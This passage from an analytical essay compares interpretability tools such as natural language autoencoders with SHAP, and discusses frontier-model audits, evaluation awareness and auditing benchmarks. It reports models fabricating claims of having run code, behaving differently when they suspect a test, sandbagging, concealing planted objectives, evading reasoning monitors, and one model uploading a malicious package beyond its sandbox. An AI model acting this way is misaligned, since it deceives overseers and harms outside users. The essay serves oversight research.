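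More generally, Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from explaining it. They imagine a description that says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the rebuilder to find the right activation. If so, the score would be the same even if the statement about bad news were false or missing.

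### The same gap as in SHAP

A false description can still allow the activations to be reconstructed successfully, just as SHAP values can add up to the right total while dividing it among the features in a misleading way.

Checking whether an NLA can reconstruct an activation from its text is a stronger test than checking whether SHAP values add up, because exact SHAP values add up for any model, while an NLA's reconstruction can fail. If the reconstruction explains 0.7 of the variance, the text carries a good deal of information about the activation, though it may still be false.

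SHAP values are, however, easier to check than written descriptions of activations. Once someone has chosen how to fill in unknown values, a SHAP value has an exact definition, and an examiner with access to the model can recompute it. A description such as "the model suspects a test" has no agreed definition in terms of activations, so no calculation can confirm it.

The variance an NLA leaves unexplained also matters. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variation in its activations. If every description left that suspicion out, the share of variance explained would fall by at most 0.001, and a developer who reported 0.70 would have no reason to notice.

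Descriptions in English are also easier to over-trust than a bar chart. Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", although it also warned that descriptions can be wrong and said it tries to confirm findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as clearing the model. They also observe that Anthropic's advice to confirm findings is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but they have no known answer against which to check a description of a production model's hidden goal.

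### Words a model had learned to hide

Researchers can check descriptions against a known answer by training a model to keep a small secret. Torrielli and colleagues used twelve fine-tuned copies of the four open models. Each copy hints at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The NLAs had been trained on the original models, which had no secret word, but their descriptions still named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

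A describer might have guessed the secret word from the conversation, so the researchers looked at the part of the prompt that was identical for all three secrets. There, the model's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent, a difference that only the activations could explain.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most of their models by describing how the altered model's activations differed from the original's. Natural language autoencoders also helped automated auditors find a planted motive in a more complicated model. These results show that descriptions can reveal things that appear nowhere in the text. However, a single word is much easier to recognise than a plan, and the descriptions at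 most positions didn't name the word.

### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues changed which descriptions training rewards. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't help a rebuilder that must make a single guess, because east and west average to zero, so ordinary training doesn't reward it. In their version, Flow-NLA, the rebuilder also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing that north and south are impossible helps it do that.

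| Model | False or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful as before. This is a real improvement, but most claims still lack support.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces free description with an attempt to recover the text the model was reading. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. On texts of up to 64 tokens, this approach beat the best earlier method tested by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about general meaning and 9.3 on questions about details. However, an auditor usually has the original text and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

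Dingeto proposes training the model itself so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In a small language model trained this way, probes could detect the chosen content reliably, and a new describer stated it correctly 44 to 46 per cent of the time, up from almost never. But the developer has to choose the facts in advance, which gives up the main advantage of an NLA over a probe.

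### Months instead of years

Criticism of NLAs arrived much faster than criticism of SHAP.

| Stage | SHAP | NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | May 2017 | May 2026 |
| Early outside criticism | August 2019, after 27 months | July 2026, after 2 months |
| Outside tests across several models or data sets | December 2022, after 67 months | September 2026, after 4 months |

One reason is that Fraser-Taliente's team reported many of the problems themselves, including that descriptions can contain false claims and that nothing requires them to be true. The team also released their code and NLAs trained for open models, which Dingeto, Lek's team and Torrielli's team then used. Lundberg and Lee released free software too, but their paper gave readers less reason to look for failures.

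Reliance on NLAs began before their publication, though. The NLA work on language switching and the rigged tool dates from the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in February. The card's summary mentions attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, but not NLAs. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared on 7 April, also used NLAs. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had added a false label to its code to mislead a grader.

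NLAs therefore contributed to two audits before outsiders could read how they worked. Outside criticism of NLAs took about five months, counting from February. If reliance on SHAP began in 2019 with the Bank of England staff's model for predicting defaults, outside criticism of SHAP took a year at most, so the difference between the two delays is smaller than it appears in the table.

Outside researchers have since tested the NLAs for open models, but the accuracy figures for the version Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 still come from Anthropic.

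## How interpretability is used in frontier oversight, and how far it resembles SHAP's case

White-box evidence, such as an NLA's descriptions, comes from a model's internals rather than its outputs or written reasoning. It now appears regularly in Anthropic's system cards and incident investigations, and through them it reaches the company's risk reports. So far it has mainly served as a check on other evidence, and no recent release of a Claude model clearly depended on it.

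### From a first trial to a regular section

Anthropic first used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tools have changed with almost every major document since.

| Document | Date | White-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 card | September 2025 | SAE features, and directions added to activations |
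| Claude Opus 4.6 card | February 2026 | Attribution graphs, SAE features, activation oracles |
| Claude Mythos Preview card | April 2026 | SAE features, NLAs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 card | September 2026 | A Claude model that reads transcripts with an NLA |
| Assessment of four security incidents | September 2026 | NLAs and the template lens |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 card | November 2026 | An investigator with interpretability tools, and a judge that scores transcripts |

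*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar finding in the summary of its Claude Mythos 5 card: the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability indicated that it knew at the time that they were transgressive.

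For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic began with transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude model used an NLA to look for places where the activations seemed to differ from or go beyond what the model under review had written. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, which people reviewed.

There were ten patterns. In one, the model suspected a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In another, it thought that the setting was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse a request, but it complied anyway. Sometimes it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggested that it had already decided to. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, but that section of the card doesn't specify which findings would have indicated one.

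In one chat with no tools for running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs". It hadn't run anything. The transcript is enough to show that the claim was false, but only the NLA's description, which includes the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", suggests that the model knew this. Knowing this would be useful because a careless mistake and a deliberate fabrication probably need different remedies. But the activations may have recorded only that the session had no code tools, and a describer could turn that into a statement about what the model knew.

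The findings also can't show how common these patterns are, because Anthropic chose transcripts that already looked bad. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version.

### What 43 per cent means

The card for Mythos 5.2 contains percentages, which are easier to quote and to misread. They come from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which AI investigators put a model through staged scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, the audit consisted of about 4,100 investigations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and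 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The 43 per cent figure counts only transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the readouts connect the model's suspicion of a test to a concrete choice it made. A score of 2 to 5 covers weak evidence, and also suspicion that made no difference to what the model did. The model may therefore have suspected a test in many of the other transcripts too. In cheema's view, confusing wording and incomplete results leave it surprisingly unclear how common evaluation awareness is.

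The post's more serious criticism is that the card contains little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either size or direction. This matters because the audit is useful only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of audit transcripts, and that suspicion of a test shapes a choice in 43 per cent. The rate of misbehaviour without any suspicion could be almost anything:

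| Effect of the suspicion | Misbehaviour without it |
|---|---|
| It caused all the misbehaviour in the audit | 0% |
| It made no difference to misbehaviour | 1% |
| It prevented all misbehaviour, in scenarios that were otherwise typical | 1.8% |
| It prevented misbehaviour in every transcript it affected | 44% |

The last row is very unlikely, but the scores don't rule it out. The first row is less strange than it looks, because a model that treats nothing as real may have no reason to hold back.

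Researchers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task on which models tend to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while the rates for Fable 5.1 were 57 and 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model's awareness can make a large difference. It did not require access to activations.

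White-box tools allow a more direct version, in which researchers add or subtract a direction associated with being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced that behaviour. Suppressing the awareness also increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect in a later Claude model, so an estimate for one model is a poor substitute for an estimate for the next.

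The published percentages also don't form a single series. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. The 43 per cent figure uses a stricter measure, which is whether that thought shaped a choice, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much awareness rose between April and November.

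### The alignment claim in the risk reports

A risk report sets out an argument about catastrophic harm, and a system card for a later model describes what has changed. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic listed interpretability as "exploratory" under the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. Under the same claim, Anthropic also listed tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage and exercises using models with planted behaviours.

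Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight main claims about misalignment, and none of them mentions interpretability by name. Claim 3, that unknown severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, has four supports:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that produced the models in question
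- the alignment assessment

White-box work contributes to the last of these supports, since it is part of the alignment assessment in the system cards. It can add only a little support for the claim, because failing to find a hidden goal with an NLA is weak evidence that there is none, for the same reason that an inactive SAE feature is. The other three supports don't depend on white-box work.

White-box work also helps auditors judge how much to trust the behavioural tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The Mythos 5.1 card accordingly puts the white-box analysis in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. If a white-box readout shows evaluation awareness that the model's output doesn't mention, an auditor has reason to give a good result on that test less weight. The readout is useful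 for this even if it is only roughly right.

Misconduct on the real internet did change Anthropic's conclusion. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### How investigators used the tools after an incident

Those incidents led to the most informative published comparison of white-box tools with other evidence. Claude models had broken into outside systems during exercises that were meant to have no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

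In July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. In a fuller assessment in September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. By then, the investigators had read the model's reasoning, interrupted the transcript to ask the model questions, edited the transcript and rerun the model from that point, and examined its activations.

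For the activations, they used NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present. That rule is sensible for this narrow question, and the template lens can't generate a false explanation as an NLA can. But both tools read the same activations, and neither shows what the model did with the concept.

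The interpretability results "weakly" suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Reruns of the model gave clearer evidence. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of output from the incident separately judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly recognised evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also added stronger signs of reality just before the model committed to uploading the package. It then said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of them, as it had before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its route to the upload.

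These experiments support the charge of recklessness without relying on a label for any internal state. The investigators still say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Familiarity also helped SHAP keep its place in compliance files. Here it leads investigators to prefer the older evidence to the newer tools, although the incident showed how misleading the older evidence can be.

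Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audit included white-box analysis, but no test combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A tool that reads activations can't make up for a missing scenario, because it can read only the activations that the tests produce.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on

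OpenAI's published evidence on the same problem is mainly behavioural. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for shifted them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

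This suggests that a single score for evaluation awareness may miss the most important factor, which is what the model infers about the evaluators' goal. peralice's result is compatible with this, because the added line described a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which comes close to naming the objective, and because the models were different.

OpenAI has also used monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of deception, as it did for the GPT-5 system card in 2025. Its researchers study model internals too, but the company has relied less on this work in its public case for safety than Anthropic has.

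Google DeepMind's use of white-box tools is clearest in the probes that check Gemini prompts for misuse. To address the risk that a model might scheme against its developers, the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework relied on testing whether the model was capable of scheming. A model that can't evade oversight is unlikely to cause great harm by scheming, whatever its goals. For models that can evade oversight, the framework proposed automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Google DeepMind had also relied on written reasoning when it investigated Gemini's shutdown behaviour.

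### No rule names a method

California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act do not prescribe an interpretability method. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act has similar requirements, and both laws let developers choose their methods.

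The EU Code is more detailed. Its examples of model evaluations include benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also mentions transparency into written reasoning as an emerging safety measure. But a developer can follow the Code without training an SAE, a probe or an NLA.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its obligations under both the Californian act and the EU Code. White-box findings therefore appear in the same documents as legally required evidence, although no law requires them.

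Two existing provisions could still give these tools legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models to use tools that reflect the state of the art. If all but one of the leading developers published NLA results, a regulator might ask why that one did not. Insurance supervisors called SHAP "state-of-the-art" when they suggested it as a condition for using complex models. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Like the American rule on credit denials, it concerns the truth of the statement, whichever tool produced it. A developer that announced that an NLA had proved the absence of hidden goals would risk breaking the law as well as being wrong.

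In lending, the duty to give reasons came before SHAP, and firms needed a tool that would produce reasons for every applicant. Frontier developers adopted white-box tools without a duty to explain their models' internal states. They can leave out a result that makes no sense, while a bank that owes an applicant an explanation can't. This removes one of the main pressures to produce explanations written just to meet a requirement, but it also lets developers publish only the results that suit them.

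### Where the resemblance to SHAP holds

Neither a bank nor a frontier developer has ground truth for the case it most wants to explain. The 43 per cent figure also depends on three steps: a tool turns activations into readouts, an investigator interprets them, and a judge assigns a score. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and any one mistake spoiled the result, about 27 per cent of the scores would be wrong.

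At some of these steps, one Claude model assesses another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that the culprit was Claude. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, too small to explain much, but SHAP has no equivalent of this bias.

The developer also chooses the tool and runs it. Anthropic selected the transcripts, decided what the investigator should look for and set the cut-off at 6, much as a bank selects the value function and the baseline. Both have an interest in the result. Anthropic has published a good deal that embarrasses it, which is some reassurance. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Mythos 5 review the draft of the August risk report against internal documents, and published the resulting criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the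 full record supports". Another criticism in the review was that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents in full. Readers outside the company can't judge whether that criticism was fair.

They can't repeat the white-box tests either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, used ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic to test Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. In a separate exercise, a METR team examined the August report's argument on misalignment, with only the internal version of the report to work from (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto or redact the team's review, but it redacted nothing and the team changed none of its conclusions.

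Frontier oversight is worse off in this respect than banking, where an examiner with access to the model can recompute a SHAP value. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them. Without such access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control.

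Access is already improving for some purposes. For its independent investigation of the incidents, METR has an agreement that covers a wide range of transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders with access to the model could try some of the reruns, but they would need its activations to check the NLA and template lens findings.

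### Where the two cases differ

Few organisations use these tools on frontier models, so a method is unlikely to become locked in through its number of users. In the earlier example of Arthur's model, SHAP needed a lead of more than 20 users before firms that preferred a rival would choose it anyway. No method could gain such a lead among five or six leading developers. A single company could still become locked in to its own method. Once Anthropic has published 32, 35, 36 and 43 per cent from one procedure, switching to a better one would break the series, so it might keep the old procedure in order to compare each model with the last.

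There is little sign of that so far, because Anthropic keeps replacing its tools. A SHAP chart from 2019 would look familiar to a bank examiner today, whereas white-box sections have moved from SAE features to NLAs within months. With frequent replacement, a discredited tool needn't stay in use for long, but validation is harder. Outside criticism of NLAs appeared about five months after their first use in an audit. If a tool is used for only six months and criticism takes that long again, most of the decisions it informs will come before the criticism, and its replacement will need its own tests.

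The ability to intervene is a real advantage of the newer tools, but a smaller one than it may seem. A bank can also intervene, by changing an applicant's income and rerunning its model, and it knows exactly what it has changed. A researcher who subtracts an "evaluation awareness" direction can't be sure what that direction represents. If misbehaviour then increases, the model may have become less able to detect that it is being tested, or less able to detect something else. Editing the prompt provides an independent check, and agreement between the two experiments would be better evidence than either alone.

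The two cases also have different readers. A loan applicant sees one letter and has nothing to compare it with, while researchers read system cards closely and quickly. The Mythos 5.2 card drew criticism from cheema within days. But experts can miss problems too, as most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey accepted scrambled charts. Experts can see that a system card omits the effect of evaluation awareness, but they can't work out that effect from the card.

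The most fundamental difference is that a language model may react to being studied. A credit model gives the same output for the same inputs, whether a customer or an examiner submits them. One attack on SHAP used a discriminatory model that behaved well on artificial inputs, but someone had to build it to do so. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Hobbhahn described models that searched for grading scripts during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Awareness of evaluation rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models.

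If a model behaves differently when it is being overseen, an overseer can't rely on behaviour alone, which strengthens the case for white-box evidence. But that evidence also becomes harder to validate, because researchers mostly validate white-box tools on staged examples, which a capable model is likely to recognise. SHAP's history offers no guidance on this problem.

### The case for using imperfect tools early

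Bankers who doubted SHAP could use a simpler model, but nobody can currently replace a frontier language model with an interpretable one of similar ability. The alternatives to white-box evidence are therefore the model's behaviour and its written reasoning. Written reasoning has been the more informative of the two, but there are several signs that it is becoming less reliable.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the worst of the incidents when Anthropic tested them, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when investigators described their question as private, compared with 13 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a harmful side task without raising a monitor's suspicion. Its success hardly changed when it couldn't write out extended reasoning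 beforehand, so a monitor that relies on finding a written plan may miss the task.

Training can weaken the evidence further. If the program that assigns rewards has access to a model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Yalvaçer notes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that this exposure occurred in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. Commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also draws attention to how much reasoning had come under such pressure.

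The weaker the written reasoning becomes, the more an imperfect second tool can add. Suppose that a monitor of written reasoning catches a share *c* of serious deception, and that a white-box review independently catches a share *t*. The review then adds

$$(1 - c)\,t$$

to the share caught. If *t* is 30 per cent and the monitor catches 60 per cent, the review adds 12 percentage points. If the monitor's rate falls to 20 per cent, the same review adds 24. The tool hasn't improved, but it has become twice as valuable. The independence is again an assumption, and a model that has misled itself in writing may well have misleading activations too.

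Using NLAs before they were fully validated also had practical benefits. Investigators who tried them on a real incident learned where the results were too weak to use, and NLA work on Opus 4.6 led researchers to faulty training data that they could check directly. Waiting for full validation would have meant missing both findings, and the need for validation might have been less obvious.

The argument supports adding a white-box review to existing checks, but not dropping one of those checks because the review's result is clean. Suppose the monitor catches 20 per cent of serious deception and a separate human review catches 40 per cent, again independently. Together they catch 52 per cent. Adding the white-box review raises the total to about 66 per cent, but replacing the human review with it lowers the total to 44 per cent.

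## Tests an interpretability tool should pass before its output counts

The value of a white-box review depends on the share of serious deception it catches, and nobody has measured that share for a frontier model. Firms began including SHAP in compliance files with a similar gap in evidence, since its early tests mostly compared it with people's intuitions. The table lists five tests that SHAP did not face before firms relied on it, adapted to the newer tools.

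| Test | What goes in | What a pass looks like | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Models with flaws that researchers planted, mixed with harmless models | Auditors name the flaws and clear the harmless models | Whether natural flaws are as easy to find |
| Negative controls | Networks with random weights, or models trained on shuffled labels | The tool finds much less than it does in the real model | Which of several explanations that beat chance is right |
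| Black-box comparison | The same models and the same total budget, with and without access to activations | The tool finds flaws that the best alternative misses | Flaws of a kind the test models lack |
| Advance prediction | New situations, and forecasts that the developer files before running them | The forecasts beat those of someone who saw only the outputs | Situations unlike any in the test |
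| Outside repetition | Code, data and access to the model | People with no stake in the result get the same answer | Mistakes built into the shared method |

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known test in which the testers already knew the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave four teams a model without telling them what its hidden objective was. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's replies during training.

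Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted this objective. The researchers invented a University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They first trained the model on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to find the objective behind these behaviors, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

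*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

Access to the training data mattered a great deal. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI auditors, an SAE helped them win only if its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE may essentially have been a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would help little in finding a flaw that didn't come from such text.

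AI auditors can start each auditing game afresh, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI auditor won 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high because the researchers developed the auditors using the same flawed model they tested them on.

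In 2026 Anthropic tested auditors that couldn't see the training data. They found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on which layer the NLA read. Output from NLAs that read a later layer often included individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

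When an audit has a success rate of 15 per cent, a discovery is valuable evidence, but finding nothing is almost no evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a motive of this kind. If one such audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 46 per cent.

Testing a tool on one flawed model can't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through example conversations in some models and through documents describing it in others, then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with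 ten guesses. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51 per cent of investigations on the easiest combination of training methods and 22 per cent on the hardest.

Every model in this benchmark has a flaw, and the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the scores don't measure how often a tool would lead someone to flag a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. The auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one correctly, and then two when they were allowed to train the models. In the first round they wrongly flagged all three harmless models, partly because those models had odd but harmless habits. A probe correctly identified one of the models that was hiding its abilities, but the harmless habits also caused false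 positives.

Anthropic's pre-release audit did better on an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. The sample was also small, and a method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in 20.

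### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The main objection to all these results is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Some evidence supports this. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerges over all of training may be more diffuse. Their own results also depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. One of their tools has the model continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation. It led to the right answer in more than 80 per cent of investigations of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from conversations. The tool may simply have prompted the models to reproduce their training documents.

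Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, so it lacks the written reasoning that might expose a natural case. People who plant a flaw can also train the model to resist the auditors' methods, as Sheshadri's team did when they taught models not to confess.

Experience with natural flaws, meaning those nobody planted, is mixed. NLAs helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, but Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5 gave no warning of the recklessness that later led the model to enter outside systems. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases because nobody knows how many natural flaws remain undiscovered.

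Finding flaws that were deliberately planted in a model is only a minimum requirement for trusting an interpretability tool. Developers could learn more by testing the tool on flaws that arose naturally. When they discover such a flaw without using the tool, they could keep a copy of the model and give it to auditors who haven't heard about the problem. There would be few of these cases, and the flaws would tend to be easy to notice, but nobody would have designed them.

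### Running the tool where there is nothing to find

A negative control applies a tool to something that can't contain what the tool is supposed to detect. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two such controls for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If the map looks the same afterwards, it can't be describing what the network learned.

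Two of the methods the researchers tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost unchanged maps however much of the network they randomised. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so people had little reason to doubt it. With some other methods, the bird remained visible, but a simple correlation revealed a change that looking at the maps would have missed: the signs of the values had become unrelated to the original ones.

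Controls need checking too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on specially built tasks where researchers knew which object determined the label.

SHAP's results were mixed and came late. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested DeepLift SHAP, a version for neural networks, four years after SHAP's release. DeepLift SHAP's maps did change when the weights were randomized. But SHAP did badly when Bordt's team ran the shuffled-label test on a breast cancer classifier. A bank could run that test on its own credit model in an afternoon.

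*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance matches.

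The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised networks as well as the real one. If *B* is the number of randomised networks and *k* of them score at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If a probe on the real model is 80 per cent accurate and probes on 7 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well, then *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of their probes does as well as the real model's.

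The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that detect whether a film review is positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks at any layer. A randomised network still preserves much of the information about its input words, and words such as "awful" indicate whether a review is positive. The same could happen with a probe for evaluation awareness, since test prompts often contain wording that reveals they are tests. SAEs trained on randomised models can also get good scores for their labels.

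Beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is right. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the components directly. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves out A predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead shows that the other explanation is also incomplete. Large networks may have backup routes that nobody knows about, so researchers may not know which components to change.

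### The best rival at the same price

An interpretability tool should find flaws that a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, would miss for the same cost. Otherwise, the tool adds expense and a new source of error. Orgad and colleagues include beating standard baselines in their checklist for useful interpretability research.

Sheshadri and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. With ordinary conversation alone, their AI auditor identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The three best tools were all black-box:

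| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |

All three techniques used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than conversation. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. They made little difference on another group, and they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on average. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the activations made results worse in every group, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads.

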